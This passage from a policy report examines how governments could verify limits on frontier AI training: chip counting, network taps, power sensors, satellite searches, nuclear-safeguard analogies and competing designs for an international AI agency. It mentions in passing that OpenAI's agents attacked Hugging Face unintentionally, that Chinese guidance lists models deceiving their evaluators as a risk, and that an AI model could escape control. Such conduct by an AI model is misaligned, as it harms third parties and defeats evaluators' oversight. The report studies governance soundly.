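| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
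| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much work the chips did, and secure computers repeat samples of the declared work | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
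| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and other sources | Third countries cannot easily check the results |

In the first three layers, inspectors have to check secret work without learning the secrets. *Fingerprints*, short codes calculated from a file, could help. Changing the file changes its fingerprint, but the fingerprint does not reveal what the file contains. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that network taps record a data centre's traffic and that the operator commits to the records in advance. Inspectors would later pick some at random and analyse them on computers with no outside connection. They would learn whether the records matched the declaration without taking away a model. If this worked, it could move AI out of Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, where inspection reveals too much for governments to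 accept it.

Several layers help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. If, hypothetically, each of six independent layers had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 98% of the time, and the last three alone would do so 87.5% of the time. But a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the figure for those three would be lower.

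Governments could introduce the last three layers soon, because these layers need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the first three until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but nobody has yet built most of the systems they describe and tested them against attack. Their working paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and had not been through formal peer review.

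### Inspectors as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could enter a data centre now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A high-tech alternative is to estimate roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But existing chips may not protect their secret keys well enough to prevent faked replies, a problem that cameras do not have.

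Inspectors with access could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

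They could also keep accounts of *chip-hours*, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of plutonium:

**chip-hours available − chip-hours verified = chip-hours unaccounted for**

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify how the operator used 97% of them, the other 3% could perform about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a third of the 10^24 limit. At a site ten times as large, the same 3% would be enough for three forbidden runs, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time. Small gaps also add up over time, as they do in a reprocessing plant. At the smaller site, the unverified 3% would exceed the limit after four months.

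Random sampling makes it easier to check that equipment still matches what the operator declared. Suppose a site has 10,000 racks of chips, and someone has altered 100 of them to evade monitoring. Inspectors who examine about 295 racks at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered rack, according to the formula nuclear inspectors use. If only ten racks are altered, inspectors must examine about 2,590 for the same chance.

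The right sample size depends on how much computing ten racks could do. If each rack holds 32 H100s, ten racks would take about three months to reach 10^24 operations, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have to examine about 2,590 racks each quarter. If the limit were 10^25, ten racks would need two and a half years to reach it, and 100 racks would need three months. A quarterly sample of 295 racks might then be enough, although inspectors would still need to do a larger check every year or two. The limit therefore has the same role as the significant quantity in nuclear inspections.

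Access is a large political demand, however, because data centres may hold military work, commercial secrets and personal records. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement. If a government refused to admit foreign inspectors, there would be no quick substitute, because most of the technical methods need years of development.

### Which IAEA methods transfer

Krawec went through 24 of the IAEA's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She considered how complex each tool would be, whether it needed several governments, who would want to use it and how soon it could start. She worked through three in detail:

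| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of published information | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary extra reporting | Companies publish more about their compute, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in each data centre | Low |

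Independent researchers could start the database without anyone's permission. AI companies already publish *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and how the company tested it, so voluntary reporting would build on an existing practice. But companies would choose what to disclose, and *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by United Nations scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

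Krawec rates the three tools by how easily someone could introduce them today. Ranking them by how useful they would be for enforcing a limit on training would almost reverse the order. An inventory of chips would be the most useful, because the other checks on declared sites depend on it. She rates it low because no organisation has the power to demand one. A treaty that created such an organisation would remove most of that obstacle.

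Tools that measure radiation or isotopes do not work for AI. A cloth wiped over a wall can reveal secret enrichment years later, but a training run leaves no comparable trace in the building, and the operator controls the computer logs. The IAEA's practice of comparing information from different sources is easier to apply to AI. Krawec recommends that AI inspectors do the same with published information, companies' disclosures and outside measurements.

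### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper on what their governments could check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It first covers how to turn broad aims into testable claims. For example, an inspector could test the claim that no training run at a named site exceeded 10^25 operations in March, but "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague to test. The paper then discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which include most of the methods described so far.

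Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with continuing access during training. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that serve the public. But Chinese rules give independent evaluators no continuing role during development, and American rules do not require one either. Evaluators trusted by one government might also fail to convince the other.

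A company could use mathematical proof to show an outsider that it ran an agreed test on the right model while keeping the model secret, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Dong says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already do this without revealing the weights or data. That is true of small calculations, but Ansari reports that such proofs are still too inefficient for large training runs. A proof that a company carried out its declared training run also does not show that it carried out no others.

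Infrastructure covers equipment such as monitored chips and network taps. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines simple checking devices in each data centre with a shared data centre that both sides have verified. The shared centre could analyse evidence without showing either side the other's secrets. According to the paper, such schemes are workable, but checking mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, is much less promising.

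David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is more pessimistic. He said in September that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He is right that neither government could confidently verify a strict limit today, but his claim is too broad, because inspectors with access could start counting the chips at declared sites without new technology.

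### What has been tried and what exists on paper

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use, and placed some in more than one group because they have simpler and harder versions. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, export controls, cloud companies' usage records, rough monitoring of electricity use |
| Needs engineering | A register of chips, proof of a chip's location by timed signals |
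| Needs research | Meters inside chips, proofs of how a company trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only if several governments approve it |

A method can be "usable" even if no one has used it to check an AI treaty. Inspectors visit nuclear and chemical plants every week, but no treaty yet provides for inspections of AI data centres. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, collect usage records for billing, and most of their customers have no reason to deceive them.

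Researchers have tested software that recognises AI training from patterns in electricity use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that it was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody was trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, false alarms could overwhelm inspectors. If a site ran 1,000 permitted jobs and one forbidden job, and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would raise about 50 false alarms and might still miss the forbidden job.

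*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which used recordings of the electrical current supplied to Nvidia's H200 chips. In some of the recordings, training was hidden inside work declared as answering users' requests. Inspectors would face this kind of deception, but the recordings were made in a laboratory, at a far smaller scale than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Network taps are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for one, and relies on other methods to find undeclared chips.

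Meters inside chips would take longest to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough chips had them. In those five and a half to eight years, China may learn to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers, which would reduce the leverage that comes from having so few manufacturers. Governments that want this option in the 2030s would therefore have to pay for the research well before they agree on a treaty.

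According to Ansari, it may be enough for monitoring equipment to show evidence of tampering, as an IAEA seal does, so it does not have to be impossible to break into. A government that damages the equipment then has to explain why.

### Finding hidden chips

All these methods work best on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the hardest part of the problem, and the part that gets worse fastest as limits fall. They start from figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest can probably be traced too, but on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it had looked only for large sites, so a broader search could find more.

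Satellites can find most data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. Smaller sites use the same kinds of cooling as hospitals and hotels. A program that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that tries to hide its chips would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site with even 100,000 chips, although they think it would be difficult to conceal.

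A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in three days but would need eight years to reach 10^27. Satellites and spies might therefore be enough to check the highest proposed limit, as long as nobody combined many hidden sites. To check the lowest limit, inspectors would have to find nearly every large group of chips. If they also tracked all new chips from the factory, they would in principle need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

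### Chips and plutonium compared

Nuclear material and AI differ in several ways that matter to an inspector:

| | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical bottleneck** | Few plants can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Even fewer companies can make advanced chips |
| **Civilian use** | Mainly power, medicine and research | Almost every industry |
| **Ownership** | Often states or closely regulated companies | Mostly private companies |
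| **Copying** | Removing material leaves a shortage | Copying weights leaves the original in place |
| **Amount needed** | Has changed little for decades | Falls as training methods improve |
| **Pace of change** | Decades | Months |
| **Unintended danger** | Mainly accidents at known plants | A system may do harm that nobody planned, far from where it runs |

The nuclear comparison holds best for chips. Like enriched uranium, they are physical objects that are expensive and difficult to make, and inspectors can count and seal them. But a chip is more like a centrifuge, because it is the machine that makes the dangerous product, in this case the model's weights. Nuclear accounting fails for weights because it relies on noticing that material is gone. A theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short, while copying a model leaves nothing missing. An agreement can therefore use inspections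 to control training, but it has to rely on computer security to stop finished models from spreading.

Private ownership is a manageable obstacle, because the OPCW already inspects private chemical companies, and governments pass laws requiring those companies to admit inspectors. The wide civilian use of chips is a bigger problem, since inspectors in a data centre might see what hundreds of customers with no connection to the agreement are doing.

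Any fixed limit on training compute would become less effective as methods improve. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that needs 10^25 operations today would need only about 10^24 in a little over three years. The nuclear equivalent would be a significant quantity of plutonium that shrank from 8 kg to 0.8 kg in the same time. Developers can also improve a finished model with additional training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, Ansari notes, or by letting it do more calculation when it answers a question. A limit on training would miss much of this improvement. The parties would have to revise the limit often, and much faster than the 27 months it took to add Novichoks to the chemical lists.

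Nuclear safeguards are also designed to catch governments that cheat on purpose. OpenAI did not mean its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the threat of sanctions cannot deter an accident that a company does not foresee. Inspectors also cannot tell how a model will behave from the number of operations in its training run. They would have to test the model itself, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still at an early stage. According to Zhao, China's official AI safety guidance already lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk. Reactor safety and the 1986 accident conventions are a closer nuclear comparison for unintended harm than safeguards are.

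### The critics and the defenders

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics she cites note that AI has many uses, that software is hard to detect, that private developers play a larger role than they did in nuclear weapons, and that people still disagree about the danger. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the IAEA's authority rests on physical measurement. Its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but nobody can measure an AI system's capabilities this way. On this view, an IAEA for AI would copy the agency's structure but lack the evidence that makes its findings credible.

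Defenders reply that the IAEA did not begin with the powers it has now. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and suggests that an AI agency could grow in the same way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the IAEA one of the clearest precedents for AI, because both technologies offer large benefits but could cause catastrophe. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more cautious. It argues that checking AI that relies on thousands of specialised chips need be no harder than the problems nuclear negotiators solved, if governments prepare. They would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly.

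Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where they differ, because finding out why a nuclear method would fail for AI keeps negotiators from copying it. That seems right, though it does not show that any particular nuclear method would work.

Critics and defenders of the nuclear comparison are partly talking about different things. Inspectors cannot measure a model's abilities as they measure plutonium, as the critics say, but they could count chips at large declared sites, as the defenders say. An agreement that limits the size of training runs could therefore borrow much more from nuclear safeguards than one that bans dangerous abilities. Defenders also find the IAEA's slow early growth reassuring, but that growth took more than a decade, and there may not be that much time for AI.

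The value of counting chips also depends on whether developers keep needing them in large groups. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers scattered across continents, using ordinary internet connections, and that it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models. If it can, inspectors would have to track much smaller groups of chips, and the critics' doubts about detection would apply to hardware as well as software.

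## Choosing an arrangement for AI

Negotiators who agree on what to measure at an AI company must also decide who will measure it. Proposals range from an agency that could order a company to switch off its chips to a collection of separate bodies with no shared leadership. Negotiators can compare these proposals by asking who would collect the information, who would verify compliance, who would decide whether a party had broken its obligations, and who would act on that decision.

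| Design | Who collects information | Who verifies | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agency | The agency, helped by governments' intelligence and whistleblowers | The agency | A council of 15 states | The agency can stop training runs; governments do the rest |
| Agency built on a monitoring network | Remote instruments and trade data | The agency's inspectors | The proposal names nobody | The proposal names nobody |
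| Phased route | National regulators, later an agency | National AI institutes, later an agency | The agency judges each country | Chip-making countries refuse exports |
| Certified countries | National regulators | An international body audits the regulators | The same body | Governments restrict trade |
| Agreement between the main powers | Each government | Each other's officials | Each government for itself | Each government |
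| Linked institutions | Many separate bodies | Often nobody | Nobody has the final say | Each government or group |

Governments would take most of the action under every design, as they do for nuclear and chemical weapons. The designs differ more in who has to be convinced before anyone acts.

### An agency that controls large groups of chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, one of the most detailed public plans for a full AI agency. According to the annotations, the draft's numbers are guesses, and governments would probably split its contents among several treaties.

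Under the draft, governments would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to report it first and hand over the training code. The run could go ahead if the agency did not answer within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. Governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared buildings, where the agency would monitor their use continuously.

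If the agency could not tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. This would cost the owner money, giving them a strong reason to help with monitoring. By contrast, a gap in nuclear monitoring mostly causes trouble for the inspectors.

The world has roughly 20 million advanced AI chips. If owners gathered them into sites averaging 10,000 chips, the agency would have about 2,000 sites to inspect, not many more than the IAEA's 1,400. But the IAEA visits each site only about twice a year on average. Keeping one inspector on duty at each site day and night would take about five employees per site, or 10,000 in total, compared with the IAEA's 300 or so inspectors. The agency would therefore have to rely mainly on cameras and other instruments, which the draft allows.

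The agency would also control research, because better methods would let developers do more within a fixed limit on training. It could ban work on better training methods or more efficient chips, interview researchers, and keep track of their jobs and whereabouts. Nuclear inspectors interview scientists but do not track their movements, and many democracies would find it hard to let an international body do so.

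A council of 15 states would oversee the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, but no veto. The agency's head could change the limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus and then vote. Ten members would be enough for a meeting, so if all ten voted, six could keep the change in force.

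That is far faster than the 27 months it took to add Novichoks to the chemical lists. It also means that the United States and China could both vote against a limit on their own companies and lose, which neither seems likely to accept. Negotiators might do better to keep the 30-day emergency power but require a larger majority for lasting changes.

### The vote on a challenge inspection

The draft treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention have opposite rules for challenge inspections. In the draft, a majority of the council has to approve one. Under the chemical rule, an inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. This is how each rule would work on a council of 15:

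| | Votes the rule requires | Fewest members who can make sure it happens | Fewest members who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft AI treaty** | 8 in favour | 8 | 8, by opposing it or not voting |
| **Chemical rule** | 12 to stop it | 4, by not voting to stop it | 12 |

Governments that want to avoid offending anyone tend to abstain. An abstention would count against the inspection under the draft, but in favour of it under the chemical rule. When the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2025, 19 of its 35 members voted for the finding. The same share of a 15-member council is about eight votes, just enough to approve an inspection under the draft. The 17 votes against Syria in 2011 would equal about seven, which is too few.

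Still, no state is publicly known to have used the chemical rule, so a favourable voting rule is not enough. The draft improves on the chemical convention in other ways. The council could order an inspection based on the agency's own analysis, so no government would need to make the accusation. The accused country would have to give access within 24 hours, whereas a chemical site can keep inspectors outside for days. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year, which might make them seem more routine.

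The draft is also weak in requiring both the accused country and the country that asked for the inspection to approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, but a government with something to hide could remove the best ones, as Iran did in 2023. A stronger procedure than either text provides would combine the agency's own right to start an inspection with the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule, and limit countries' right to refuse inspectors.

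### Permission to use force

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require a country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft also lets any party act alone. A government with "credible evidence" that someone was building superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, even in a country that had never joined. The government should try sanctions and the Security Council first unless time was short. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the council would review the attack only afterwards.

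This clause follows fairly naturally from the belief that one such system could kill everyone, because if enforcement had to wait for a vote, a single failure might leave no chance to try again. People less certain of the danger will see a treaty that lets powerful states bomb others based on their own judgment of the evidence.

Using force also raises legal problems. A treaty cannot bind countries outside it, and the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The draft invokes self-defence, but many governments reject that argument when the danger has not yet appeared. An attack could also make inspection harder. The IAEA lost track of uranium in Iran after the strikes of June 2025, and an attacked country could hide its remaining chips in the same way. Copies of a model's weights would be much easier to hide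 than uranium.

### A network that raises the alarm

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want a new agency, but one that depends less on governments' willingness to accuse each other. They would model its dealings with industry on the OPCW's and have it rely on remote instruments, as the test-ban organisation does. They oppose giving the job to the IAEA.

A worldwide network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing patterns, along with readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when a government asked or the data looked odd. An unusual pattern of computing could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the automatic trigger is necessary because states do not request such inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector.

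Automatic triggers would remove the need for an accuser but could produce too many visits. Suppose the network monitors 2,000 data centres and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm every month. That gives 20 false alarms a month on average, or 240 a year, more than the 210 industrial inspections that the OPCW planned for 2026. The agency could first ask the operator for an explanation within, say, 48 hours. If these explanations resolved nine in ten false alarms, inspectors would make only 24 unnecessary visits a year.

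Like the superintelligence draft, the proposal also calls for protecting national technical means from interference. This protection would make a network work much better, because electricity and export data come largely from the governments and companies under suspicion, and satellites offer an independent check on that data.

But the proposal covers only how to collect and verify information. It does not address whether governments would agree to it. A treaty based on it would also have to specify who decides whether a country has complied and what happens after that decision, which the proposal does not explain.

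### Building up from national rules

The plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield finished in September 2024, starts from what governments already do. National regulators would first require companies to report large training runs, then to assess their risks beforehand, and eventually to get permission for them. National AI institutes would test models together and agree on methods. An international agency would grow out of this cooperation. It would first compare companies' promises with outsiders' findings, and only later try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also spread the benefits of the technology.

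Countries would join to get chips. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency judged compliant. The NPT similarly forbids exports of nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. A country could not avoid this control for long by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date within a few years. Members would also need to know who owned the chips. Belfield thinks a register could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

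Belfield concedes that this would encourage smuggling, antagonise China and divide the world into countries that may have the technology and countries that may not, as many governments complain the NPT does. He replies that American export controls already deny China the best chips, whereas the agreement would give it a way to earn them.

That reply works only if the United States would sell its best chips to a compliant China. On 16 November 2026 it instead tightened its controls again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best chip China could buy with a licence was the second-tier H200, and that China was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own. Access to chips is probably a much better incentive for countries such as Saudi Arabia,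 which import advanced chips and have no comparable industry.

Belfield thought an agency of American allies, without China, was the more likely result. Such an agency could reassure its members about one another but not about China, the country they worry about most. The first steps of his plan also relied partly on reporting rules from a 2023 American executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a phased plan needs laws that can survive a change of government.

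### Auditing the regulators

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries rather than inspect companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government's rules and regulators met a common standard. Belfield notes that this differs from an IAEA for AI in degree, because an organisation could generally check regulators and still visit a few important sites.

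Civil aviation is the main model for AI. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments rather than airlines, checking whether each one has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a proper way of issuing licences. In 2015 it found serious weaknesses in Thailand and issued a warning. Japan and South Korea blocked some new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered its own rating of the country. Thailand reformed its regulator, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. ICAO's auditors could not ground aircraft, but other governments could restrict access to their airports.

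Trager and colleagues propose using trade to give AI certificates similar force. Governments would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Foreign officials would rarely need to enter a data centre, so companies' secrets would stay with their own national regulator. Countries that would refuse ordinary inspections might therefore accept this arrangement.

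The weakness of certification is that auditors see how a regulator works but may not see what it has missed. The American aviation regulator had an excellent reputation when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Auditors would find deliberate cheating even harder to catch. A government with a secret AI project could run an exemplary regulator for everyone else and tell it to ignore that project. Certification is therefore better at dealing with careless companies and weak regulators than with an arms race between governments.

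It would also be hard to apply to the United States, the most important country. The United States has no federal law that specifically requires AI companies to report incidents, so auditors might well have to refuse it a certificate. Other governments would then have to stop importing goods made with American AI, and few seem likely to do so.

### An agreement that the main powers check themselves

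The United States and China could also inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did under the INF Treaty. They would declare their largest data centres, admit each other's officials and take disputes to a joint commission. They would not need to set up an agency or wait for dozens of countries to ratify a treaty.

The superpowers were roughly equal when they did this. Trump believes the United States is ahead in AI by at least a year. He told reporters in September, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that thinks it is ahead expects to reveal more in an inspection than it learns. This is a stronger objection to Chinese experts studying American models than to their counting American chips, so hardware is probably the easier place to start.

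A limit agreed between two countries must also bind their companies abroad. Otherwise, a Chinese company could rent chips in another country and train a model above the limit there. The countries that rented out the chips would also have to share their records. Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). If he carried this out, inspectors could count American computing power more easily.

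Everyone else would have to trust the two governments' account, as they did under the INF Treaty. An AI model that escaped control could directly harm countries outside the agreement, so they have more reason to want a neutral report.

### Linked institutions without a centre

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick predicted that a *regime complex* would govern AI, rather than a single agency. A regime complex is a group of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. Climate policy already works like this, with a scientific panel, several treaties, separate funds and a coalition of cities. For AI, different bodies would assess the science, set standards, share the benefits and deal with threats to security.

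Klein and Patrick see practical advantages in having separate bodies for different subjects. Governments can make progress on one subject without waiting for a treaty on all of them, and each body can have the members that suit its subject. For example, a security group could consist of a few countries with advanced AI, while nearly every country could belong to a body that shares the benefits of AI.

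Parts of such a complex already exist. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of national AI institutes, which test models and compare methods. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research, and governments discuss AI in a separate UN dialogue. None of these bodies has a legal right to inspect a data centre in another country.

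The drawbacks that Klein and Patrick describe also appear here. With nobody in charge, important work can be left undone, and no institution has the job of verifying compliance. Dissatisfied governments can also set up a rival body or use whichever existing one suits them. The world will probably get a regime complex if nobody designs anything else, but a designer can still improve it by identifying the missing function and assigning it to an institution.

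### What governments wanted by December 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 listed signatories were leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not listed at launch, but the list stayed open. Among the signatories, the Netherlands has unusual influence over chip production because ASML is Dutch.

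The signatories asked companies to accept pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI reached certain levels of ability.

"Enable" could mean anything from publishing methods to sending inspectors, and the text gives the institution no power to make findings or impose penalties. This vagueness probably made it easier for 20 countries to sign. A body that did only what the text asks could be as small as the secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention. It would also need someone to decide whether an AI system had crossed a threshold. Otherwise, its members could argue about whether they should be meeting.

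China has gone further in founding an organisation, but for a different purpose. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Sudan and Togo signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 34.

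A council will take WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a European report on Chinese standards policy. Xinhua describes WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and does not mention inspections. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, asks whether the UN could leave WAICO out of the UN's own talks on AI if WAICO produced binding rules. WAICO could produce such rules, but it may find it awkward to restrict members it has promised to help with AI.

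Kazakhstan signed both initiatives, so they do not have to become rival blocs. But a country that dislikes strict checking could point to its membership of one body as a reason not to join the other. The founders could reduce this risk by using the same definitions of "incident" and "large training run".

The United States supports neither proposal for a strong global body. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He also called the technology almost completely good but said it needed careful watching. Back in Washington, he said the United States and China could work together on safeguards, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins", using the initials of "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI (Global Times). These remarks leave room for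 a limited agreement with China but very little for a global agency.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI is known mainly from Bessent's television interview of 20 November. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI in general, and neither government announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement, which the White House put in writing, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

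The unwritten promise has some value because an officer who objects to an automatic weapon can now cite both presidents. But it does not define "involved", which could arguably describe an officer who approves a target two seconds after a computer suggests it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

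No one is responsible for checking the two presidents' promise, and checking it would be very difficult. An inspector would have to watch a command post during a war, or examine military software whose secrecy matters more to a government than the promise does. The two countries could instead exchange their written rules on who must approve an attack, and hold joint exercises where officers explain how they would apply those rules. This would show whether the two presidents meant the same thing, but it would not prove compliance.

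The presidents' incident channel, agreed in September, is closer to an institution, because somebody has to answer it.

### The case for an agency now

Supporters of an agency can argue that one takes years to build. If governments signed a treaty in January 2027 and kept to the timetable of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the first inspection would take place around June 2031. At least two and perhaps eight cycles of AI progress would have passed by then, based on the estimate of 6 to 24 months per cycle. Governments that waited for a disaster before creating an agency would have to improvise while they built it, without the help that an existing agency gave them after Chernobyl.

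An agency founded now would have nothing to enforce, since no government has accepted an international limit on training. The early IAEA had this problem and inspected very little for years. The test-ban organisation is a more encouraging precedent, because it built most of its monitoring network without a treaty in force. But its stations measure tremors and air that cross borders, whereas most instruments for checking AI would need to be inside data centres. While it waited for a limit to enforce, an AI agency could develop inspection methods, but it could not monitor anyone who refused.

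Opponents also say that an agency without the United States and China would be irrelevant, because their companies train the most advanced models. This objection is serious but not decisive, because American companies also run large data centres in countries whose leaders signed the September call, such as Ireland and Singapore, and those governments could admit inspectors under their own laws. The inspectors would learn how to work in a real data centre, though they would not find out what was happening in data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The US government might also threaten to withhold chips from any country that let them in.

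Another danger is that a bad design could be hard to change. The IAEA's members agreed in 1999 to enlarge its Board and still have not done so. An agency designed around large training runs could be just as slow to adapt if developers learned to do without such runs. The founders could guard against this by putting technical limits in an annex that is easy to change and by giving the agency a five-year mandate that governments would have to renew. However, a short mandate would make it harder to hire good people.

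A weak agency might also do harm by giving people false reassurance. A company could advertise that it cooperated with international inspectors even if they saw only what it chose to show them. The agency could publish what it was unable to check, as the IAEA does to some extent when it declines to draw a conclusion about a country, but people who read the advertisement are unlikely to look up the exceptions.

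These objections count much more against an inspectorate with full legal powers than against a small technical staff that prepares for one. Thirty specialists at €250,000 each, including equipment, would cost €7.5 million a year, about 9% of the OPCW's budget. They could write procedures, test instruments and train national officials. With that work done, governments might start inspecting a year or two sooner if they agreed on a limit, and they would have lost little money if they never did.

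### Work that can begin without an agency

Several functions need no new organisation, provided that somebody accepts the job:

| Function | Who could start | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public record of models, chips and data centres | Independent researchers | Whatever companies keep secret |
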